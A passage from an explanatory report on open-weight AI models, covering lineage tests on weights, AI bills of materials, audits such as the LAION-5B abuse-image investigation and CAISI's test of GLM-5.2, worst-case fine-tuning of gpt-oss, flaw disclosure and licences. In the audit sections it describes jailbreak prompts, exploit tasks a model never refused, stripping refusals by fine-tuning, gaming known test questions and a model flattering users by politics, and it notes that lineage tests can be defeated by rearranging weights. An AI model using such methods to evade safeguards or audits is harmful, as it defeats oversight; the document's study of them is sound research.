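2. Make 99 copies of A, each with its hidden units in a random order.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to B.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is, and call this number k.

The result is a p-value, which is the probability of such a close match if the models are independent:

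p = (k + 1) / 100

If the models are independent, the original order has no special connection with B, so it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the 100 versions and will come first one time in a hundred. If none of the 99 copies is as similar to B as the original, k is 0 and p is 0.01. If 62 copies are, p is 0.63.

Zhu and colleagues applied this test to models whose history they knew. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

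| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | True relationship | p |
|---|---|---|
| The first LLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.98 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | 0.63 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derivative | 0.01 |
| Code Llama | Derivative | 0.01 |
| Llemma | Derivative | 0.01 |
| Orca 2 | Derivative | 0.01 |

The test separated the two versions of Vicuna, which share a name but have different ancestors. It also recognised Llemma, a mathematics model, after additional training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used in Llama 2's original training. Comparing what the models write would have been less reliable, because Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did.

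With 99 copies, p can't fall below 0.01, however close the match. A platform that compared one upload with 500 unrelated models would expect about five results of 0.01 by chance, and it couldn't use p to tell these from a real match. Using 999 copies would lower the minimum to 0.001 but take about ten times as much computation.

Zhu and colleagues therefore developed faster tests that match each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the matched units are in the same positions. Among the 210 pairs of 21 models, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The tests also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

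Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple tests by rearranging the weights in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. A more robust test by Zhu and colleagues compares two sets of weights that must be rearranged in the same way for the model to keep working. It still recognised a derivative after the researchers had retrained any one of the derivative's layers of hidden units from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had probably reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, although its results for 141 pairs of independent models were as expected.

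*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents another method that resists such disguises. In the paper's benchmarks, it perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independent models. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it was 76 times faster than the nearest robust alternative. It also correctly classified ten publicly available Llama 2 models, three as related and seven as unrelated. These results are encouraging, but they come nowhere near testing the method on the scale of Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models.

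### What a match proves

In the test by Zhu and colleagues, a very low p-value is strong evidence that two models did not start from independent random weights. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third model. The test can't tell these cases apart, and it doesn't show when anyone changed a model or what data they used.

Distillation copies no weights, so the test also classifies a distilled model as independent of its source. For Skywork-OR1, a successful test would show the link to Qwen but not the influence of DeepSeek's R1.

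If the rejected applicant's lawyer obtained the recruiter's copy of the hiring model, the test could show that it was related to the large company's base model. That would refute a claim that the recruiter had trained it from scratch. It would not show whose work caused the rejection, because the cause could be the base model, the hiring records, the compression or the recruiter's cut-off.

### Reconstructing a family tree

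Knowing which models derive from which helps people respond to newly discovered flaws. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that manipulative prompts designed for a parent model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for an unrelated model. Anyone who finds a prompt that manipulates a parent therefore has good reason to warn the developers of its derivatives.

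To draw a tree, an investigator also needs to know which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out that most similarity measures give the same result whichever order the models are compared in. Its own method compares the directions in which related models' weights have changed to identify the original model and distinguish parents from siblings. For models available only through a paid service, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* proposes inferring the order from changes in the probabilities the models assign to particular texts.

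Merged models have more than one parent, and simple arithmetic can sometimes recover how much came from each. Suppose one weight is 2 in model A, 7 in model B and 4 in the merged model. If a share s of the merged model came from A, then 2s + 7(1 − s) = 4, so s is 0.6. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, applies the same idea to samples of many weights. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, compares the sample with a database of well-known base models, and returns an answer with a probability, or no answer if the evidence is weak. This works best when the real parents are in the database.

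Sampling matters because comparing every pair among three million models would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. Comparing each model with 500 well-known base models would take 1.5 billion, and a platform could spread out the work by testing new models as they arrive. Casper and colleagues add that existing methods still have difficulty with merged models, distillation and deliberate concealment, as well as with scale.

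### Proving how a model was trained

A developer who expects questions about a model's origin could create evidence during training so that others don't have to reconstruct it later. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods, known as proof of training, for showing that a model came from a particular training process without revealing the training data.

The developer first publishes a short code calculated from the training data. Changing even one record would change the code, so the developer can't secretly swap in other data later. After training, the developer publishes a mathematical proof that running the stated procedure on those data produced the released weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data.

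The software firm could use such a proof to show that it had trained on a particular file of hiring records, or that it had left out a certain type of record. But the proof would be just as valid if the managers whose decisions those records describe had been biased. A more immediate obstacle is the computation required, which Casper and colleagues consider far too great for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data. Existing methods also mainly verify simple facts, such as whether the training data included a given item, and many safety procedures are hard to define precisely enough to prove. Casper and colleagues expect these proofs to be useful for safety only in niche cases, even if they come to require less computation.

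Chae and colleagues suggest digitally signing the model card, which would take far fewer resources. The signature would show who issued the card and whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether the card was accurate.

### Bills of materials

Software companies have a simpler way to record what their products contain, called a software bill of materials. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with the supplier and version of each. These lists proved useful in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component in many commercial products. Companies with a list could search it for Log4j, while others had to inspect their systems or ask their suppliers.

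CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for these lists, now have fields for AI models and datasets. An AI bill of materials for the hiring system might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Large company | Exact version, licence and a code that identifies the file |
| Hiring records | Software firm | Source, dates and a link to the datasheet |
| Fine-tuned model | Software firm | Parent model, training settings and test results |
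| Compressed model | Volunteer | Parent model and compression method |
| Screening program | Recruiter | Instructions, cut-off and date of installation |

If the large company announced a flaw in its base model, the recruiter could search the list and find that the flaw might affect its own system. Software could copy most entries automatically into each derivative's list, so the list would depend less on each developer's patience than a written card does. The entries would still be the suppliers' own statements, however. A hosting platform could check the declared base model with an ancestry test, but would have no comparable way to check a claim about where the hiring records came from.

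The list also isn't enough to predict how the components will behave together. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can treat applicants very differently, whereas every copy of the same Log4j version contains the same code. A base model is also harder to replace than Log4j because a fine-tuned model doesn't contain it as a separate part. Companies could replace Log4j and leave the rest of a program largely as it was. To correct the base model, the software firm would have to repeat the fine-tuning on a new version, the volunteer would have to compress the result again, and the recruiter would have to install and test the new copy.

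## What can audits find, and what do they miss?

A recruiter can learn from a bill of materials which base model a hiring system contains, but somebody has to test the system to learn how it treats applicants. An audit is a structured test of whether an AI system, or the way people built it, meets a stated standard. How much an audit can find depends largely on who carries it out and what they can examine.

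### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They know how they trained the model and can fix faults before release, but they choose which results to publish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that developers of closed models mostly ran evaluations in-house and disclosed the methods and results selectively.

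An independent body, such as a government institute, a university or an auditing firm, has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result. But if the developer pays, it can pick an auditor it expects to be lenient, and the auditor may want to be hired again. Accountants who audit companies' finances face the same temptation, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. As of January 2024, AI auditors had no widely adopted norms of their own.

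Members of the public can also test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. They don't need payment or approval of their findings. But no one is required to test a model, so a famous one may attract hundreds of testers while the software firm's hiring model attracts none.

### Questioning a model from outside

In the simplest audit, the auditor treats the model as a black box, sending it inputs and reading the outputs. A rejected applicant's lawyer could submit the same application under different names and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much access. The method works on any kind of model and shows how the system behaves in practice. In the hiring example, the results would reflect the recruiter's instructions and cut-off, which nobody could find in the weights.

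Rare faults are easy to miss this way. Suppose a fault appears in a share p of a model's outputs. The probability that n randomly chosen outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the auditor needs enough outputs that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For a fault that appears once in 1,000 outputs, n is 2,995, or about 3,000. In general, n is roughly 3/p, so a fault that appears once in a million outputs takes about three million samples. A short test could miss even the one-in-1,000 fault, yet a service that produces a million outputs a day would repeat it about 1,000 times in that day.

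The calculation also holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones people will use. Attackers search for unusual inputs that make a model fail, and random sampling may miss them. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can guarantee how a black-box system will behave. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how the models reached their answers.

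### What weights and training data add

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Run test questions and look for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
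| White-box | The weights and the model's internal calculations | Guide the search precisely, study how the model works and train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to its cause and choose tests the developer did not run |

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to the input would push the output towards a failure, make that change, and repeat. This finds many failures that guessing would miss. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training had only hidden.

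White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor can hold many conversations and find no flattery, but the next one might contain some. An auditor with the weights can check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to users' politics. An auditor could run the same check for an applicant's group in the hiring model, although finding that the model registers the group would not prove that it uses the information. These techniques are imperfect, and nobody fully understands how a large model works.

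Developers of closed models worry that auditors might leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work in secure rooms at the company. Open-weight models don't have this problem because everybody already has the weights. Their auditors more often lack outside-the-box information. In the hiring example, an investigator with the weights could measure the gap between groups, but would need the firm's hiring records to discover that managers had favoured group A.

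### The LAION-5B case

In 2023, researchers at Stanford University found child sexual abuse images through LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. They could do this because the dataset was open, and nobody could have counted the images from the generators' weights. The non-profit organisation LAION had built the dataset from a broad crawl of the web. It contained 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, and developers downloaded the images from the links for training.

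LAION had filtered the links before publishing them, but its leaders knew that illegal images might get through, according to public chats that 404 Media found. David Thiel, who led the Stanford investigation, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the investigation began after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious material and could not get anyone to act.

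*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several ways of detecting abuse images without looking at them. The team took links that LAION's own software had rated as probably explicit and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches. The team then used the confirmed matches to select more links for checking, and compared fingerprints listed in the dataset with those held by an American child-protection organisation.

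The team identified 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse images in LAION's dataset, about one in every 5.8 million. An auditor picking links at random would have had to check about 17 million for a 95% chance of finding even one. At PhotoDNA's default limit of five requests a second, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. The team could search efficiently because LAION had published its ratings and fingerprints along with the links.

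The true number of abuse images in the dataset is uncertain. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel guessed that the dataset had contained two to five times as many as the team found. LAION (2024) later compared its data with over 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, which it called an upper limit. That figure falls within Thiel's range, but it covers only images those organisations already knew about. The fingerprints LAION used for images also change when a picture is edited, so they would miss altered copies.

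LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, but publishing a corrected version was difficult because anyone could compare it with the original, and a list of the deleted links would have been a guide to illegal images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries as well, so that the comparison would not reveal which links were illegal. It published the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with 5.5 billion links. It also urged people with old copies to delete the entries it had removed, but could not make them do so.

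Cleaning the data did not change any model already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. That model remained on Hugging Face for eight months after the Stanford report. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it was downloaded there over six million times in a single month.

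Runway, the company that created Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The model and hundreds of derivatives were still on Civitai, another hosting platform. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it had no knowledge of the training data and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

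The audit established what was in the data, but not how much the illegal images had changed the models. The Stanford report, quoted by 404 Media, said the images likely had some influence, particularly where the same image appeared repeatedly. But a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, so removing every illegal image from a dataset may not stop a model from producing new ones.

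Thiel suspected that other image generators had similar problems, but their developers had not published the data. An open dataset can therefore look worse than a secret one simply because outsiders can examine it.

### A government audit of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did not need Z.ai's cooperation for its July 2026 audit of GLM-5.2 because it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on rented servers. It used the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

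CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) corrected Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability fell between those of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The audit reports that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test whose questions CAISI had kept private. Because the questions are private, developers cannot train on them, but other researchers cannot check the results.

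The findings on safeguards were mixed, and depended on how CAISI asked for help:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | It refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known manipulative prompts |
| 10 practical tasks that involved building exploits, without an openly malicious purpose | It never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | It answered more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
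| Hidden instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries | None of the publicly known attacks succeeded |

An auditor who ran only one test would have found the model either fairly reluctant to help hackers (the first test) or not reluctant at all (the second). Thirty requests is also a small number, so even if GLM-5.2 had refused all of them, and they were a random sample of what hackers ask, it might still comply with nearly 10% of such requests.

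CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any added filters. This fairly compares what users get when they buy access to a closed model or run GLM-5.2 themselves, but it doesn't show which developer's training produced stronger refusals. CAISI is independent of Z.ai but not neutral, since it is an American agency comparing Chinese and American products. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, researchers elsewhere can at least repeat the tests that used public questions.

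CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with prompts, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test any version of the model with the refusals removed.

### Testing the worst case

An audit of a closed model mainly needs to test the version the company offers. A criminal can modify an open-weight model before using it, so an audit of the released version may show little about the danger. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure this danger by making internal versions that no longer refused harmful requests and giving them extra training in biology or hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

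Researchers studying gpt-oss considered an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The released and modified versions differed most clearly on a set of questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%. An auditor who tested only the released version could have wrongly concluded that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

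On other tests, the modified model did less well. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest, though the two performed similarly on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. Extra training in hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, and its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as stopping too early. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

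OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model had not reached the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI's researchers managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and someone with better tools might later get more out of the same weights. Repeated attempts also raise the model's success rate, which they estimated would reach 75% on professional-level hacking puzzles with 367 attempts at each. They did not modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the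 outcome, but it published enough detail for others to criticise the method.

Few developers seem to publish tests of deliberately modified versions of their open-weight models. For a 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues surveyed technical reports, mostly on models popular in October 2025, and found such tests only for gpt-oss. They knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published them before release, though some developers may have run them privately.

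Z.ai has since endorsed worst-case testing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it published with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI in 2026, calls such testing a necessary step before an open release and recommends giving auditors full access to the model. The framework reports that selected security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights, but such an evaluation is not the same as testing what an attacker could turn the model into.

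### Three million models

In an audit of every model on Hugging Face, judging the outputs would be harder than generating them. The site hosts more than three million models, so taking 3,000 outputs from each would produce nine billion. At one output a second, a single processor would need 285 years, but a thousand processors could finish in about 15 weeks. If a program then checked the outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 30 false alarms per model, or 90 million in total. A model that gave a harmful output once in 1,000 times would produce only about three real alarms.

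One set of questions also wouldn't suit every model. A test for a hiring model is useless for a speech recogniser, and the auditor would need a separate sample for each kind of fault that appears only in a particular language or situation. Casper and colleagues add that testing modified versions is especially expensive, because the auditor has to retrain each model as well as query it.

Auditors can reduce the work by starting with the most popular models. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, and checking 3,000 outputs from each would mean checking only 600,000 in total. Auditing these models would be a good way to find faults that could spread to many derivatives, but it would miss faults that downstream developers add. The number of downloads is also a poor guide to how many people a model affects, since a hiring model with a single user can reject thousands of applicants.

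### Reporting a flaw

Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. LAION complained that Stanford had not done this. The researchers had known about the images for weeks or months, but LAION learned of the report from journalists. It argued that the delay had left harmful links available for longer.

Reporting flaws privately works less well for open-weight models because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes, a correction helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. A researcher can't warn all these developers privately because nobody has a complete list of them. A public warning would reach more of them, but it would also tell attackers how to exploit the copies that nobody has updated.

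How much detail to publish depends on the flaw. If the software firm learned that its hiring model was biased, a full public account would help recruiters and applicants and be of little use to an attacker. A researcher who finds a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards might announce that the flaw exists, suggest a defence, and share the prompt only with the developer and the largest hosting platforms.

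Auditors may not be free to disclose what they find. A company that hires an auditor can require confidentiality, which protects its secrets but can also keep people from learning about a fault that affects them. Independent researchers have no such contract, but they may fear a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues found that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test safeguards in good faith. Some forbid or obstruct such tests.

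### Tests that may be illegal

Testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse images could create them, which is a crime in many countries. Searching for existing images is also illegal, so the Stanford team relied on fingerprints and on an organisation with permission to look. The technology news site DIGIT reported in 2025 that British developers could not test their models for this ability because they risked prosecution for creating or possessing the images.

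The British government proposed a legal defence for such tests in November 2025. The defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made or shared without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Technology companies and child-protection charities could be authorised to test models before release.

The government had proposed the defence as an amendment to a bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. But provisions of a British Act often take effect only when ministers bring them into force. Before generating anything, a developer would therefore need to confirm that the defence is in force and that its own authorisation covers the planned test.

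The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence for AI models that someone has optimised to create child abuse images. An auditor doing worst-case testing, which means modifying a model to see how dangerous it could become, might make such a model and would need a defence that covers this offence as well. Authorised testers could examine an image generator before its release, but most people who later fine-tune it would not be authorised to repeat the test.

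## Can licences restrict harmful use?

Many developers who publish model weights also publish an acceptable use policy that forbids uses such as harassment or fraud. Some include these restrictions in the model's licence. A licence is a permission with conditions, and software licences usually rely on copyright.

Copyright law normally forbids copying someone else's work. The owner can allow copying on certain conditions, and can sue anyone who copies without meeting them. In 2008, an American appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that owners can also do this with software they give away. But courts treat some licence terms as ordinary promises, which an owner can enforce only as a contract. They would likely treat a ban on harassment this way, since it has little to do with copying.

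### Three kinds of licence

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use. Apache 2.0 grants users a licence to the contributors' patents, but ends it for anyone who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent. MIT has no explicit patent clause.

Responsible AI licences grant broad rights but forbid listed uses, and they require anyone who shares the model to impose the same bans. BigScience wrote the best-known one for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and Stable Diffusion came with a closely related licence. Company licences, such as Meta's for Llama, add terms that protect the company's business.

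| Clause | MIT and Apache 2.0 | BLOOM's licence | Llama's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use, change and sell the model | Anyone | Anyone, except for forbidden uses | The same, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission |
| Forbidden uses | None | A list that includes discrimination, medical advice and some fully automated decisions | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy, including illegal activity, deception and military use |
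| What must accompany a copy | The licence and copyright notices; under Apache 2.0, also a note of any changes | The licence, a note of any changes, and the same bans for the next user | The licence; since Llama 3.1, some derivatives must also have names that begin with "Llama" |
| What the developer can do about a forbidden use | Nothing, because the licence forbids none | Restrict use of the model | End the user's licence |

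A recruiter who used BLOOM to reject applicants automatically, and rejected far more people from one group, might break two of the bans in BLOOM's licence. Doing the same with a model under the MIT licence wouldn't breach that licence, though it might break employment law.

### Why a use ban is not open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software rules out licences that discriminate against a "field of endeavor", such as those that forbid military use. Its newer definition of open-source AI also requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. BLOOM's licence prohibits some uses, so it doesn't meet this requirement, however much BigScience disclosed about the model. Llama's licence fails for the same reason, and also because it treats the largest companies differently.

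Open-source licences can't ban particular uses, partly for practical reasons. A program may contain hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of bans, the program's developer would have to check them all before every new use. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) add that open-source licences give everyone the same rights, so people can contribute without worrying that others will gain an advantage over them. Developers can still ban some uses, but they shouldn't call the result open source.

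Bans on certain uses can also conflict with another licence on the same model. The GPL, a common software licence, requires derivatives to carry the same terms without further restrictions. A developer who merged a GPL model with BLOOM would have to pass on BLOOM's bans, even though the GPL forbids adding them.

Apache 2.0 has no such rule, but Chae and colleagues argue that it leaves no room for use bans either. The licence grants broad rights, lists all the conditions for sharing copies, and doesn't require users to accept anything. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. A user who breaks the policy can therefore point to a licence that allows the same use.

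### What developers choose

Chae and colleagues also counted the licences of the 500 popular models whose cards they examined. Of these models, 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. For 89 of them, a custom licence included the bans on certain uses, and the other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy. The 106 exclude Qwen's 96 models because neither their cards nor their licences mentioned Qwen's policy. Including them would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40%, but nearly half of those models would have a policy that conflicts with their licence.

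*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found responsible AI licences on 12.1% of models across Hugging Face, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences.

Several leading developers have chosen permissive terms since the start of 2025. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT in January 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 that August. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 followed in 2026 under a modified MIT licence that requires large commercial users to credit the model. Meta had loosened its terms slightly in 2024 by dropping a rule against using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. Permissive terms make a model easier for a company's lawyers to approve, which may explain part of the shift. As a result, some of the most capable downloadable models have no enforceable list of forbidden uses.

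### Who owns the weights?

If a developer has no copyright in a model's weights, it can't sue anyone for copying them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think that copyright probably doesn't cover model weights in the United States.

American copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process then sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to giving an artist instructions, and doesn't treat the user as the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers have no more direct control over a model's weights than the user has over the picture. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

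A developer could argue that copyright should cover model weights because it covers the ones and zeros of an ordinary computer program, which people can't easily read either. But those usually come from code that a programmer wrote, and weights have no such human-written source. Copyright probably does cover the small program that developers publish to run a model, but users can replace it. A developer could also argue that the weights are a compressed copy of training material it owns. That would be awkward for AI companies, because authors who sue them also argue that models contain copies of the training data.

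The answer may differ in the European Union, where the law gives a separate right to those who invest in building a database, even if the database has no author in the copyright sense. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model.

If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright in weights is unlikely, the problem affects other licence terms as well as use bans. For example, the developer of a model released under the MIT licence couldn't use copyright to make people keep its name on copies of the weights. Chae and colleagues agree that such copyright is unlikely, but wrote in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent.

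### Can a contract replace copyright?

Without copyright, a developer can argue that users agreed to a contract. But American states can't use contract law to recreate rights that Congress deliberately left out of copyright, and courts disagree about when a contract does this.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced terms that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, affects only the people who agree to it. In 2022, another appeals court ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Since Genius didn't own the lyrics, the court considered the claim an attempt to control copying through a contract.

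Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to do better in court than bans on training competing models. A ban on impersonating people protects their privacy, a different purpose from copyright's. A ban on training a competing model with a chatbot's answers restricts copying of text that the company doesn't own, much as Genius tried to do with song lyrics. But bans on harmful use could also fail in court. In 2024, a federal judge rejected claims by the social media company X against a firm that had collected public posts, ruling that X's terms would have created a private copyright system. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that controls every use of its weights through standard terms.

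A contract also requires agreement. People who download Llama from its official source must click to accept Meta's terms, and American courts usually enforce terms accepted this way. Courts are more sceptical when a website only links to terms that visitors have little reason to notice. People regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a website that let people use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms.

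Copyright applies to everyone, but a contract normally binds only those who made it. Suppose the large company in the hiring example bans discriminatory use in its licence, and the software firm clicks to accept. If the firm uploads its fine-tuned model without the ban, the recruiter who downloads it has not agreed to the ban. The company may have a claim against the firm but probably none against the recruiter.

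### How terms get lost

This happens often. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models to the programs that use them in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They started with 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that mentioned them. They then checked whether each program actually loaded the model, since code can mention a model without using it. This left 6,999 models and 362,424 links between a model and a program with known licences.

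In 35.5% of these links, the program's licence conflicted with the model's. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, which often bans certain uses, and the program had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences were to programs with the same kind of licence. Laufer and colleagues similarly found that derivative models tended to have more permissive terms than their parent models.

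The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one defines a conflict. Under two older sets of rules, designed mainly for ordinary software, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links counted as conflicts. The 35.5% may also overstate the number of real breaches. A program that downloads Llama when someone runs it may contain no copy of the weights, so its author could arguably put the program under MIT without relicensing Llama. Still, anyone who reads only the program's licence won't learn about Meta's bans.

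Many of these conflicts seem to come from carelessness, since a tool built by Jewitt and colleagues found a compatible licence for the program in 86.4% of cases. Where no licence fits, the developer has to choose another model. For instance, if a model's training data came with a ban on commercial use, a commercial product that uses the model can't resolve the conflict by changing its own licence.

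Models are often shared without their licence terms, even when the licence is permissive and requires very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of programs on GitHub. Only 5.75% of the programs that used a model with complete licence documents kept its notice.

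Most developers don't pass on a model's licence text, even though copying the short file takes seconds. Users who receive a model without it may have no valid permission to use the model, although this matters less if weights have no copyright. The omission is a bigger problem for use bans, because these developers seem unlikely to pass on a list of bans that could put off their customers.

The number of licences in each product makes this harder. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, note that developers choose among software licences, licences for creative works and licences written for AI, with no accepted standard. Reuse also takes little computing power. According to Duan and colleagues, training an adapter involves only 0.1% to 1% as many weights as the full model has, and one graphics processor is enough. A developer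 can therefore quickly combine material under several licences, but may need a lawyer to check whether the licences allow it.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains it examined for software built on language models. In one common case, a model was released under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but was trained on data whose licence forbids it.

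Software can find some of these conflicts. The tool in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024) maps how a project used its data and models, then checks whether their licences are compatible. But it needs accurate records of what a model was built from, and many developers don't keep them.

### Catching a violator, and then what?

Even if a ban is valid and binds the recruiter, the large company still has to find out that the recruiter broke it. When a developer used OpenAI's technology to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips in January 2024, OpenAI closed the developer's account. The developer of an open-weight model usually has to wait for a victim, a journalist or a researcher to report the problem.

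To enforce a licence, the licensor needs someone to sue, but a violator may be anonymous, have no money or live in a country where an American judgment has little effect.

Even a successful lawsuit over a licence breach might not achieve much. Contract damages normally compensate a party to the contract for its own loss. If a recruiter uses a model that unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants, the model's developer may have lost nothing, and the applicants usually can't claim under a licence they weren't party to. The developer can end the recruiter's licence, but the recruiter still has the model file. A court order to stop using the model would be more useful, if somebody can check whether the recruiter obeys it.

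As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a licence's ban on harmful use. They considered fake sexual images an ideal test case, because most licences for open image models prohibit them and there was clear evidence of misuse. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used open models to make such images, but under California law, not a licence.

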